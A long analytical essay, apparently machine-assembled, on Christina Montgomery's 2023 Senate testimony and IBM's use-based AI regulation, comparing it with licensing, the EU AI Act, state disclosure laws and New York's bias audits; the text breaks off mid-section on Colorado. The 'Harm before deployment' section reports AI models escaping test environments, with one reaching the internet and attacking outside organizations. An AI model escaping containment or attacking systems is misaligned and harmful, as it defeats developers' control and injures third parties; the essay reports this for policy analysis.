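# Christina Montgomery's Senate testimony on AI oversight, May 16, 2023

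## The hearing and what Montgomery asked Congress to do

On May 16, 2023, Christina Montgomery, then IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, testified before a U.S. Senate subcommittee on how Congress should regulate artificial intelligence. She asked for what IBM calls precision regulation, which means regulating specific uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with stricter rules for riskier uses. Two other witnesses testified with her. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, suggested that the government license the most powerful AI models. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and a longtime critic of current AI methods, wanted independent scientists to examine AI systems before companies release them widely.

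OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT less than six months earlier, and it released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. A group of AI experts responded with an open letter calling on OpenAI and other companies to pause development of more powerful models for six months. Marcus signed the letter, as O'Brien noted in *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate 'increasingly powerful' A.I. systems* (2023). European lawmakers were already working on a broad AI law, but O'Brien saw no immediate sign that Congress would write one.

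The subcommittee's chair, the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, opened the hearing by playing a recording that sounded like him. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he explained that the voice came from cloning software trained on his floor speeches and that ChatGPT had written the text when asked how he would begin. He said he worried that the same tools could have produced an endorsement of Vladimir Putin.

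Senators brought up social media all morning, mostly to admit that Congress had handled it badly. Blumenthal said Congress had failed to "meet the moment" on social media and now had to do better on AI. Richard Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, cited Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. He said Congress had given a young industry breathing space, and he was not sure he was happy with the outcome. Chris Coons of Delaware thought that acting as late on AI would do far more harm.

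Montgomery was a lawyer and compliance executive. She had joined IBM as senior counsel, first worked on privacy in the early 2000s, and spent almost five years as secretary to the company's board before she became chief privacy officer around 2019, according to a profile by Bryant, *IBM's CPO 'on the cutting edge' of technology in privacy*. Her new job included getting an AI ethics board running, and she co-chaired it at the time of the hearing. She also sat on the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the president; NIST (2022), the US standards agency, lists her among the appointees of April 2022. She later served as acting head of IBM's government and regulatory affairs, according to *Christina Montgomery*, a profile from NACD, an association of corporate directors. In May 2025, after 30 years at IBM, she left for a similar post at General Motors, according to Bloomberg Law's *GM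 Hires IBM's Top AI Governance Lawyer as Ex-Law Head Exits* (2025).

Durbin found it odd that large companies had come to the Senate to ask for regulation, and he asked Montgomery what had changed. She answered that not much had changed for IBM, which depends on its customers' trust in the technology and had been calling for precision regulation "for years now".

### Where precision regulation came from

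The record supports her claim. IBM was already using the phrase by July 2019, though for a different problem. In a post by Ryan Hagemann, one of its policy executives, IBM asked Congress to narrow Section 230's protection without abolishing it, and to aim the new duties at the companies best able to remove illegal content.

Montgomery and Hagemann then wrote IBM's *"Precision Regulation" and Facial Recognition*, which sorted the technology by what it does for its users. Some systems only detect that a picture contains a face. Others compare a face with one stored profile, as a phone does when it unlocks, and others search a whole database for a match, as police do when they look for a suspect. They argued that a smartphone and a police body camera should not come under the same rules, and that cities that banned government use of facial recognition outright risked losing its benefits along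 with its harms. They also wanted to prohibit its use for mass surveillance and racial profiling, and to put database-matching products on the US export control list. An export list takes account of destination and use, but it works by naming products, so IBM's own proposals did not fully separate regulating a use from regulating a technology.

The Senate testimony was based on IBM's *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, by Hagemann and his Brussels colleague Jean-Marc Leclerc. IBM published it on January 21, 2020, the day before Ginni Rometty, then its chief executive, was due to lead a panel on AI in Davos. In *The next frontier in tech policy*, Brody and Carville (2020) described the aim as a consensus on rules that might be stricter than industry would write alone but milder than governments might impose. Chris Padilla, then IBM's vice president for government affairs, told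 them that if companies refused or waited, governments would probably react to some event with "prescriptive, top-down regulation". None of this makes the proposal wrong, but the release of ChatGPT was roughly the kind of event Padilla had in mind, and IBM went to the Senate with a plan it had written three years earlier to prepare for one.

Hagemann and Leclerc wanted companies to appoint a lead AI ethics official, assess the risk of each system, disclose the use of AI, explain how a system reaches its conclusions, and test it for bias. Two of their headings, "Different rules for different risks" and "Don't hide your AI", appear almost unchanged in Montgomery's testimony.

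### The four requests

Montgomery submitted a written statement, *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM* (2023), and read a shorter one aloud. She began the written version by comparing AI, which she called "just a tool", to a wrench. People use a wrench to assemble a desk or build an airplane, she argued, but the rules for desks and airplanes depend on what each is for, not primarily on the wrench. She then made four requests of Congress.

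Montgomery wanted stricter rules for an AI system that helps decide who gets credit, housing or a job than for a chatbot that recommends restaurants. Policy writers call decisions like these high-risk uses because they can seriously harm people, and she wanted the strictest rules to apply to them.

**Clearly defined risks.** Montgomery wanted high-risk uses defined in advance, so that developers, who build AI systems, and deployers, who use them on or with people, know which rules apply. She proposed judging risk by the size and likelihood of the possible harm. She did not list high-risk uses herself, though she noted that people often cite police investigations and credit applications, and she did not say who should write the list.

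**Transparency.** People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and developers should disclose technical information about their models, including their training data.

**Showing the impact.** Companies should have to carry out impact assessments for high-risk uses and attest that they have done so. These assessments are documented tests of how a system performs and whom it could harm, including tests for bias. Deployers of some high-risk systems, such as those used in law enforcement, should keep monitoring and retesting them.

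These demands are firmer than IBM's in 2020. Hagemann and Leclerc had left the first judgment of risk to the company that provides or owns the system, while Montgomery wanted a common definition set from outside. They also thought policy could encourage bias testing through shared standards and best practices, without "new and potentially cumbersome AI-specific regulatory requirements". Montgomery asked Congress to make assessments compulsory where the stakes are high. She did not keep the explanation of individual decisions as a separate demand. The requirement for an ethics official now came under what businesses owe society, where she wrote that companies must have "(or be required to have)" strong internal governance.

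She also disagreed with people who wanted to treat generative AI, which produces text or images on request, as a special case. She wrote that regulating such systems "in a vacuum", apart from any application, would be a "serious error" and would arbitrarily hold back innovation, whereas rules tied to risk would still cover new applications if the technology developed in unforeseen ways. IBM had an obvious stake in this, having announced watsonx, a new set of AI tools for business customers, the week before.

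### What changed when she spoke

Montgomery made the same four requests aloud as in her written testimony, in the same order, but cut much of the argument around them. She kept the line about AI being a tool but dropped the wrench example. She also left out the restaurant chatbot, the two measures of risk, the parenthesis about requiring internal governance, and the whole passage on generative AI. Without that last passage, the senators in the room never heard her call Altman's kind of approach a serious error. She spoke right after him, but their disagreement came into the open only when senators later pressed her on agencies and licenses.

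The largest omission from the opening Montgomery read aloud was the demand that developers disclose their training data. Transparency there meant telling consumers that they are interacting with an AI. Her short speaking slot is enough to explain the omission, and the transcript does not support reading it as a retreat, even though AI companies guard their training data closely. When Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked the witnesses about systems trained on personal data, Montgomery said people should know what an algorithm was trained on. When John Kennedy of Louisiana asked what she would do as queen for a day, disclosure of training data was the first concrete thing she named.

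In the closing passage of both versions, Montgomery said that the era of AI "cannot be another era of move fast and break things". Mark Zuckerberg had made that phrase Facebook's motto in its early years, meaning that engineers should ship a product quickly and repair the damage afterward. Critics later used it as shorthand for everything they disliked about social media companies. Rejecting it suited an audience of senators who had spent the morning regretting how they had handled those companies.

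The other half of the contrast differs between the written and spoken versions. In writing, she continued, "But neither do we need a six-month pause", rejecting a specific proposal that Marcus, the next witness, had signed. Aloud, she said that "we don't have to slam the brakes on innovation, either". This opposed something vaguer that hardly anybody was asking for, since the letter left most AI research untouched. Either way, she placed IBM between releasing first and stopping altogether, a range wide enough to include Altman's licenses and Marcus's safety reviews as well.

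In both versions, her reason for not stopping was that "these systems are within our control today". She gave no evidence for this, and Marcus contradicted it within minutes. He compared current systems to bulls in a china shop, "powerful, reckless, and difficult to control", and said that even their makers did not entirely understand how they worked. If he was right, rules about where companies may use a model would not ensure that they can make it behave as intended.

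### Questions about a pause and about jobs

Near the end, Hawley returned to the proposed pause and asked each witness whether the signatories had been right. Marcus first corrected Hawley, saying the letter covered only systems beyond GPT-4, not AI research in general. He said he had signed it "spiritually, not literally", and that he would instead hold back deployment to something like 100 million people until someone outside the company had reviewed the system. Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to in the next six months, but he preferred safety standards to a pause of fixed length.

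Montgomery answered briefly that the time would be better spent on ethics and responsible technology than on a halt to development. Hawley asked whether a pause would help people develop safety protocols. Montgomery replied that she was "not sure how practical it is to pause" and repeated that safety protocols should come first. Her written statement had raised a different objection, that a pause was unnecessary because the systems were under control. At the hearing she doubted that anyone could bring one about, which is compatible with thinking it would be a good idea. Blumenthal and the New Jersey Democrat Cory Booker then argued more bluntly that a pause was impractical. Blumenthal said foreign rivals would carry on, and Booker said no body existed that could enforce a stop. Marcus conceded that a pause was unrealistic.

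Montgomery got two questions about jobs and never answered the second, which was harder. The first came early on, when Blumenthal, who called the loss of jobs his biggest nightmare, asked the witnesses what they expected. Montgomery said AI would change every job: new ones would appear, many more would be transformed, and some would "transition away". She pointed to her own team of AI governance specialists, whose roles had not existed a few years before, and to IBM's pledge to train 30 million people by 2030.

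In his second round, Hawley told Montgomery that her company had announced it was "potentially laying off 7,800 people", a third of its non-consumer-facing workforce, because of AI. He was referring to remarks that IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, had made two weeks earlier, which Montgomery had not mentioned. Hawley put the layoffs first in a list of harms and went straight on to the pause, and she did not return to them.

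Hawley had the right number, but he misdescribed a forecast, and part of the forecast reduction was to come from not filling posts as people left. In an interview that Ford reported in *IBM's CEO expects A.I. to be so good at back office work* (2023), Krishna said that IBM would suspend or slow hiring in back-office functions such as human resources. These functions employed about 26,000 of IBM's 260,000 people, and he could "easily see" AI and automation replacing 30 percent of them, or 7,800, over five years. IBM was also laying off perhaps 5,000 people that year, but Ford reported those layoffs separately and did not tie them to AI. IBM disputed the word "pause" as well, telling the newspaper City AM, for *IBM could replace almost 8,000 jobs with AI*, that it had no blanket hiring pause in place.

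Still, the forecast deserved an answer, because it seemed to conflict with Montgomery's written statement that the role of AI is "to augment, not replace, human expertise and judgement". Krishna had talked about replacing people, and he expected software to take over chores like employment verification letters entirely. One could reconcile the two by saying that such letters involve little judgment, but "transition away" understates what happens to the person who used to write them.

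Just before Hawley's list, Blumenthal had asked the witnesses whether the three principles from his opening remarks, transparency, accountability and limits on use, were a good starting point. "One hundred percent," said Montgomery, adding that industry should not wait for Congress. The principles were hard to reject when stated so generally, but Blumenthal had meant something fairly demanding by them. He wanted companies to give independent researchers access to their systems, and he wanted AI companies and their clients to be liable for the harm they cause. He was also ready to ban uses where the risk is extreme. None of this was among Montgomery's four requests, although elsewhere in the hearing she supported holding companies accountable and spoke approvingly of the European bill, which would outlaw certain uses. Marcus also endorsed the principles, but said everyone already agreed on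 them and the question was how to "put some teeth in it".

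## Regulating uses of AI or licensing powerful models

Montgomery's argument for precision regulation depends on where AI does harm, not on how powerful the underlying model is. She told Durbin that lawmakers should regulate AI "at the point of risk", meaning the point where "technology meets society". The wrench comparison rests on the same idea. She would then set how strict a rule is by the size and likelihood of the harm. A chatbot may often recommend a bad restaurant, but the harm is small. A biased credit system can keep a family from buying a home, which justifies strict rules even if the system rarely goes wrong.

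Altman suggested that the government license the development and release of models above some threshold of capability, and he told Kennedy that a new agency should grant the licenses and be able to revoke them. When Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked where the threshold should be, Altman said the easiest measure was the computing power that goes into a model, but he preferred to define it by what the model can do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. Models would have to pass safety tests before deployment, and outside experts would audit them. One test he mentioned was whether a model could copy itself and escape "into the wild".

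Marcus wanted a review like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives new drugs. Before offering a system to about 100 million people, a company would have to show outside scientists that its benefits outweigh its harms. An agency would monitor the system after release and could recall it. Marcus would therefore base regulation on how many people a system reaches, while Altman would base it on how powerful the model is and Montgomery on how it is used.

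### Her answers on a new agency

Lindsey Graham, the South Carolina Republican, pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license from a commission. Altman and Marcus agreed with him that AI needed an agency. Montgomery said she "would have some nuances" and wanted to build on existing regulators. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, Graham interrupted her repeatedly. He asked whether an agency should regulate the technology, and she answered, "I don't think so." When he asked whether companies should need a license to produce such tools, she said, "some of them, potentially, yes". She had begun to explain that Congress must first define the risks when he moved on to Section 230.

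Her "potentially" was the closest she came to Altman's position, and she didn't get to clarify what she meant. She may have been conceding under pressure, but the answer also fits her own scheme, since the government could license AI tools for particular dangerous uses without licensing general models.

Montgomery returned to the subject of a new agency, unprompted, in her exchange with Senator Coons. She said that creating one could slow down regulation of "real risks right now" and that existing regulators had made clear they could act in their own fields. Coons replied that those regulators were short of resources and lacked many of the legal powers they needed. Montgomery agreed, answering "Absolutely" and "Correct." This concession weakened her argument about speed, because regulators without the necessary powers also have to wait for Congress.

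Booker noted that several federal agencies regulate cars and asked Montgomery whether she could imagine a need for a nimble, specialized agency for AI. She replied, "Oh, absolutely. Yes." He then asked whether she would encourage Congress to work out what such an agency should look like. She said Congress should make sure it had the skills and resources to regulate uses of AI and understand emerging risks, and ended with "So, yes". It is unclear which question she was answering with that last "yes". Peter Welch of Vermont, who was about to reintroduce a bill for a digital commission, later counted two of the three witnesses in favor of an agency, and Montgomery did not correct him.

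A week later she took a clearer position in *Why a single AI regulator just won't work*, an op-ed in The Hill. She wrote that Congress should make "every agency an AI agency". The Federal Railroad Administration understands railroads and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration understands cars, she argued, while a new AI regulator would know neither industry and would take years to set up. She wanted more money and AI expertise for existing agencies, and a central "Center of Competence" to advise them but not regulate. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, had made much the same case on the day of the hearing. It added that the United States had never created a federal internet agency or required every internet company to get a license.

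The railroad example is persuasive because railroads already have a regulator. Montgomery acknowledged to Coons that many of the problems under discussion "span multiple domains, elections and the like", and an advisory center could not order a company to fix a fault that affects all of them. A new agency would not necessarily do better. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, warned that Congress could create ten agencies and companies would still "run circles around them" if the agencies lacked scientific expertise. His warning applies equally to the existing agencies Montgomery wanted to rely on.

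### What IBM and OpenAI stood to gain

Montgomery wrote in The Hill that her reasons came from historical precedent, "not ideology or corporate self-interest", but IBM did have a commercial interest. It sells AI to businesses, and its new watsonx range included AI governance software, which helps companies document, test and monitor their AI systems. Rules for high-risk uses would require banks and employers to do that work. Montgomery told the senators that IBM had been one of the first companies to market toolkits for problems such as bias. But the rules would also add to IBM's customers' costs, and a company looking only for easy sales might have asked for less regulation.

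OpenAI could gain from licensing in a different way, because a license could make it even harder for newcomers to join the small number of companies that Altman said would be able to train the most advanced models. Marcus raised this danger as regulatory capture, in which rules look strict but mainly keep out small competitors. Altman said the burden should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that smaller companies and open-source projects should have room to work. But he also told Hirono that the licenses were not for what models could do at the time, so OpenAI could have kept selling its existing products without one.

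An academic writing in The Conversation also worried that the industry would come to influence a new agency, and proposed licensing the auditors who examine AI systems instead of the companies that build them. That would reduce the advantage to large developers, but it would not settle whether auditors should examine the model or its uses.

### One model, three uses

A single model could recommend a restaurant, score a loan applicant and write false information about a polling place. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota gave an example of the third use at the hearing. She said her staff had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Bloomington, and it had directed voters to a made-up address, 1234 Elm Street.

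Under Montgomery's scheme, the restaurant recommendation would require little more than telling customers that they are dealing with AI. The loan score is a high-risk use, so the lender would have to test the system for bias, attest that it had done so and keep monitoring the results. A banking regulator could enforce this, and the lender is the right party to hold responsible because the fairness of the scores depends partly on its own data and cutoffs.

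The polling place example is harder to regulate by use, because Klobuchar's staff used a general chatbot that its developer had not offered as an election tool and no election office had deployed. If an election office set up a chatbot for voters, its purpose would be obvious, and Montgomery told Coons that any algorithm in that setting should come with disclosure of its data and performance.

A license would cover all three uses, though not equally well. Examiners might find out whether the model can manipulate people or help make a pathogen. They would learn little about whether a particular bank treats its applicants fairly. They could require the developer to direct voting questions to official sources, but a model too small to need a license can invent a street address just as easily. Marcus's review would probably catch this error more reliably than either of the other schemes, if the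 chatbot had enough users to need a review.

Hirono told Montgomery that the same AI tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, and that she did not see how a scheme based on use could separate the two. She thanked the witnesses without waiting for a reply. She also had doubts about licensing, saying she could not imagine a license that would cover the "vastness" of the technology.

The best reply starts by separating fraud from accident. If someone deliberately sends voters to the wrong address, the law can punish that act without deciding whether the tool was dangerous. An accident like the one in Bloomington calls for a duty on the developer. Regulators could treat offering a chatbot to the public as itself a use, and require the developer to test it for serious, foreseeable errors. Altman's answer to Klobuchar supports this approach. He said OpenAI could detect someone generating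 large numbers of misleading tweets, even where a single one would be harmless, and a regulator looking at one tweet could not see that pattern.

Montgomery's own measure of risk supports the same conclusion. If a million voters ask a chatbot where to vote and it invents an address once in every thousand answers, a thousand people get false directions. That error rate is a property of the model in that kind of conversation, and the developer is best placed to measure and reduce it. So Hirono was right that rules for separate uses leave a gap, but filling it does not necessarily require licensing. A legislature can attach duties to a general-purpose model, one that people can use in many ways its developer did not choose, without requiring the developer to get permission to release it.

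### Europe regulated both

Montgomery told Coons that the conception of the EU's AI Act was "very consistent" with precision regulation. This fairly described the Act's original structure. The Act bans some uses, such as social scoring by governments, and puts heavy duties on high-risk ones, such as hiring tools. It requires disclosure for certain systems and leaves most others, such as spam filters, largely alone.

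Five days before the hearing, however, two committees of the European Parliament had adopted a text that also put duties on providers of foundation models, the large models on which companies build many applications. The vote was 84 to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*. Inside Privacy (2023), a law firm's blog, called the new duties perhaps the most significant change from earlier drafts. Montgomery's praise for the bill fit its older provisions much better than these duties, which conflicted with her written objection to regulating generative AI on its own. She did not mention the change.

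The final Act kept both parts. According to Nemko Digital, a compliance firm, providers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content since August 2, 2025. The summary resembles the training-data disclosure that Montgomery wanted. Providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must also evaluate the models, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

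As adopted, the Act presumed that a model posed systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a test close to the simpler of the two thresholds Altman described to Ossoff. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of finding that a model meets the threshold, but may argue that the model does not pose such risks, according to the law firm WilmerHale (2025). The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, including its capabilities and market reach. Providers do not need permission before release, so these rules are not a licensing system.

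The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Coons's worry about resources applies here too, because the unit that holds these powers had 36 people, according to The Next Web.

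### American rules for frontier models

American states also began to regulate the most advanced, or "frontier", models. California's governor signed a law in September 2025, and New York's signed a similar one, the RAISE Act, that December. Liccardo (2026), in *AI doesn't need a regulator. It needs a referee*, described California's requirements as publishing safety protocols, independent evaluations and test results. These duties apply however a model is used, which departs from Montgomery's approach. They stop short of the licensing Altman proposed because no official has to approve a model's release.

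Liccardo recounts that the Trump administration suggested a vetting scheme that would have blocked the release of models it judged unsafe, then quickly backtracked. In May 2026, the administration also delayed an executive order on closer scrutiny of AI models.

Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from California, doubts that fixed safety rules would work, because developers themselves cannot predict or explain everything their models do. His bill would have a federal center identify the safest current practices and would shield developers who match those practices from some state liability. Banks and drug companies would still answer to their usual regulators for how they use AI. The bill keeps the best part of Montgomery's plan, in which sector agencies oversee the companies that use AI, and adds the technical examination of models that her plan lacked. His doubts about testing also apply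 to licensing, because a license is useful only if the tests behind it are reliable.

### Harm before deployment

Montgomery's assurance that AI systems "are within our control today" has held up poorly. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organizations, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). In the OpenAI case, a research model that the company used only internally had the broadest confirmed role, according to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026).

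Montgomery said "today" in 2023, when AI systems were much weaker, so the 2026 incidents cannot prove her wrong on that point. They are stronger evidence against her view of where regulation should begin. Precision regulation assumes that AI becomes dangerous when someone deploys it for public use, but in these incidents AI affected the outside world while its developers were still testing it.

A defender of precision regulation could answer that testing a model is also a way of using it. Congress could classify experiments on an AI agent's hacking ability as high-risk and set rules for containing the agent. That seems sensible, but a regulator would have to know roughly what a model can do before deciding which experiments need strict containment, so the rule would still depend on capability.

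The rival plans had a similar gap. Marcus proposed a review before wide release, and he distinguished deployment from research, which he thought had to continue. A license required only for release would also have come too late. But Altman's opening statement covered development as well, and a license at that stage could have set conditions for testing. Marcus did anticipate the type of danger, telling Hirono that Auto-GPT, a program that gave a language model access to the internet and to source code, frightened him because of its possible cybersecurity risks.

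Europe's rules for powerful models may not cover these incidents either. Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act, as quoted by the AI safety organization Apollo Research, exempts "research, testing or development activity" before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Küsters concluded in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this exemption probably puts the OpenAI case outside the Act's reporting rules. Herbosch and Hannes Bastians (2026) take the opposite view in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, but warn that companies may not have to report future cases.

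Part of the disagreement is about when a company has put a model into service. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines four ways to read the Act as covering models that a company deploys only internally. If the Act does cover them, its exemption ends once internal deployment begins, even if the company never sells the model, although Apollo Research acknowledges some uncertainty about general-purpose models. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reported that it was unclear how this applies when a model escapes a supposedly contained test and affects real systems.

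The Commission has not accepted that the incidents fall outside its authority. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office found the documents both companies had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The requests asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot escape. In early December 2026 the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January, and that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the companies successfully invoke the exemption, European lawmakers will have to amend the Act to cover the stage at which these agents did their damage.

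## Telling people they are dealing with AI and testing high-risk systems

Montgomery's requests for transparency and impact assessments contained three duties, and she was most exact about the one that is easiest to meet, telling consumers that they are dealing with AI. Companies would have to give this notice when contact begins. The duty would presumably fall on whoever runs the chatbot, though Montgomery left Congress to decide which uses it covers. Developers would have to disclose details of a model's performance and training data to "society", but she did not specify when. For impact assessments, she did not say who should receive a company's attestation, or whether the assessment had to come before the system went into use. IBM's earlier paper, by Hagemann and Leclerc, was clearer about timing and called for bias tests before deployment and again, as appropriate, during use.

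A one-word difference between Montgomery's written and spoken testimony changes what a company would have to do. She wrote that consumers should know "whether they have recourse" to a real person. A bank could meet that standard with no staff on its customer line, as long as it told customers so. In the hearing, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, she said they should know "that they have recourse", which assumes that a person is available. She may have changed the word while shortening the text. No senator asked which version she meant, and state lawmakers have since had to choose between the two.

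### Factsheets and training data

Montgomery's template for technical disclosure was IBM's AI Factsheet, which she compared to a nutrition label. A factsheet accompanies a model and lists its purpose, the data that went into it, its test results and where it performs badly. IBM researchers proposed factsheets in 2018, borrowing the idea from the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document in which a manufacturer vouches for its own product. IBM wrote its factsheets for "clients and partners", but Montgomery asked Congress to have developers inform everyone.

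Blumenthal also asked whether independent laboratories should produce nutrition labels. Marcus was in favor but saw a scientific problem. He said that the more a model's training data contain what a test measures, the less the test shows about how the model will handle something new.

Suppose a developer reports that its model answered 80 of 100 medical questions correctly. If 60 of those questions were in the training data and the model had memorized their answers, it got only 20 of the 40 new ones right. A patient with a new question is relying on a model that is right half the time, while the label shows 80 percent.

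So an accuracy score needs information about the training data beside it, and Montgomery was right to ask for both. A high-level summary of the data is not enough, because it would not show whether a particular set of test questions was included. California's Assembly Bill 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post such a summary since January 1, 2026, and the EU now requires something similar. Marcus later told Blumenthal that the general public does not need to know exactly what is in a system, as long as some enforcement body can look at the data and run its own tests. That seems better, and it would also let developers keep trade secrets from competitors, but it depends on having a regulator with enough staff to do this work.

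### The disclosure laws

Utah passed the first American state law specifically on generative AI, which took effect on May 1, 2024. Most businesses had to disclose their use of AI only if a customer asked. People in licensed occupations, such as doctors, had to disclose it without being asked. Amendments in 2025 narrowed both duties. The customer now has to make a clear request, and licensed professionals have to disclose AI use unasked only in high-risk interactions, such as those involving health or financial data or legal or medical advice from AI.

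This follows Montgomery's principle of different rules for different risks, but it falls short of her statement that "no person, anywhere" should be tricked into dealing with an AI, because someone who has mistaken a chatbot for a human has little reason to ask.

In 2018, five years before the hearing, California passed a law banning bots that hide what they are in order to sell something or influence a vote. In 2025 the state added Senate Bill 243 on companion chatbots, which people talk to for friendship or emotional support. Article 50 of the EU AI Act is broader than any of these laws. It requires providers to design their systems so that people learn they are dealing with AI no later than their first interaction with it. It also requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated content and labels on deepfakes.

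| Law | Scope | What triggers the notice | Penalty | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah, 2024 act as amended in 2025 | Businesses and licensed professionals that use generative AI with consumers | A clear request; for licensed professionals, also any high-risk interaction | Up to $2,500 per violation | In force |
| California, 2018 bot law | Bots that seek a sale or a vote online | Intent to mislead people about the bot's identity | None of its own; up to $2,500 per violation under unfair-competition law | In force since July 2019 |
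| California, Senate Bill 243 | Companion chatbots | A reasonable person would take the bot for a human; for known minors, always, with regular reminders | At least $1,000 per violation, through private lawsuits | In force since January 2026 |
| EU, Article 50 | AI systems that interact directly with people | Any interaction, unless the use of AI is obvious | Up to €15 million or 3 percent of global turnover | In application since August 2, 2026, with extra time for some older systems to mark their content |

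Article 50 comes closest to what Montgomery asked for, because people get the notice without having to request it. None of the four gives people a general right to reach a human.

### What people do with the notice

In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to sales calls from human workers or a chatbot. In some calls, the chatbot disclosed at the start that it was a bot. Without this disclosure, it sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. With it, purchases fell by more than 79.7 percent, and customers became curt and judged the bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

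This is a good argument for making disclosure compulsory, since few companies will volunteer it if they lose four sales in five by doing so. It also counts against Utah's approach of waiting for the customer to ask. It is harder to judge whether the customers were better off for knowing. They may have avoided a purchase they might have regretted, or turned down a decent offer because it came from an AI.

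At the hearing, senators worried more about persuasion than about sales. When Hawley asked about manipulation of voters, Altman included disclosure among the remedies and recalled that people had learned to doubt photographs once they knew about Photoshop. The evidence that disclosure protects people from persuasion is weak. Gallegos, Shani, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the participants who saw a label, 94.6 percent believed it, yet the labels made no significant difference to how far people changed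 their minds, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they meant to share it.

The word "expert" may have made the AI seem somewhat more authoritative, and reading one message is not much like having a long conversation with a chatbot. Still, a voter who knows a machine wrote an argument can find it just as convincing.

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labeled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or written by a person. The effect of labeling a headline false was about three times as large. A voter who saw the invented polling address that Klobuchar described would learn more from a correction than from a notice that AI had produced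 it.

The case for Montgomery's consumer notice therefore rests mainly on honesty. People are entitled to know whether they are talking to a person or an AI, even if knowing does not protect them and testing matters more for preventing harm.

### Bias audits in New York City

New York City has more experience than most places with something like Montgomery's impact assessments. Its Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks job candidates. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500 each.

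The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group with the highest rate. Suppose a tool screens 200 men and 200 women and passes 100 men and 60 women. The selection rates are 50 percent and 30 percent, so the impact ratio for women is 30 divided by 50, or 0.60. Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. The tool would need to pass 80 women to reach 0.80.

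Luck is an unlikely explanation with groups this large. If the tool were equally likely to pass men and women, a gap this wide would appear less than once in ten thousand trials. If it had passed five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio would be the same but would be very weak evidence that the tool favors men.

The ratio does not explain the gap. Perhaps fewer of the women had experience the job requires, or perhaps the tool marks people down for career breaks that are irrelevant to the work. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks good employees, since choosing at random would give a ratio close to 1.00. New York's audits cover sex, race and ethnicity, including combinations of them, but not age or disability. The city sets no passing score, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.60 and keep using the tool, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

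For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Fewer than 5 percent of the employers had posted an audit, but this isn't a compliance rate, because nobody outside the companies knows how many were required to post one.

The city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole criterion, outweighs every other criterion or can overrule human judgment. An employer can therefore give a recruiter the final say, conclude that the law does not apply and post nothing. An outsider cannot tell whether that employer is exempt or breaking the law. Employers with the worst ratios have the most reason to decide they are exempt, since publishing those ratios could help a rejected candidate sue.

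The city agency in charge has done little to find out. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the agency had received only two complaints in about two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 line about hiring tools did not reach the right office. Relying on complaints was unlikely to work, because rejected applicants seldom know that software screened them.

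### Colorado drops its assessments

Colorado came closer than New York to what Montgomery had proposed. Its 2024 AI Act required reasonable care from developers and deployers of high-risk systems in several fields, as well as annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The act never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 30, 2026. Then in April 2026, Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which had already sued California over its training-data law, asked a federal court to block the act. xAI argued that it was unconstitutionally vague and compelled speech, LawFuel reported.

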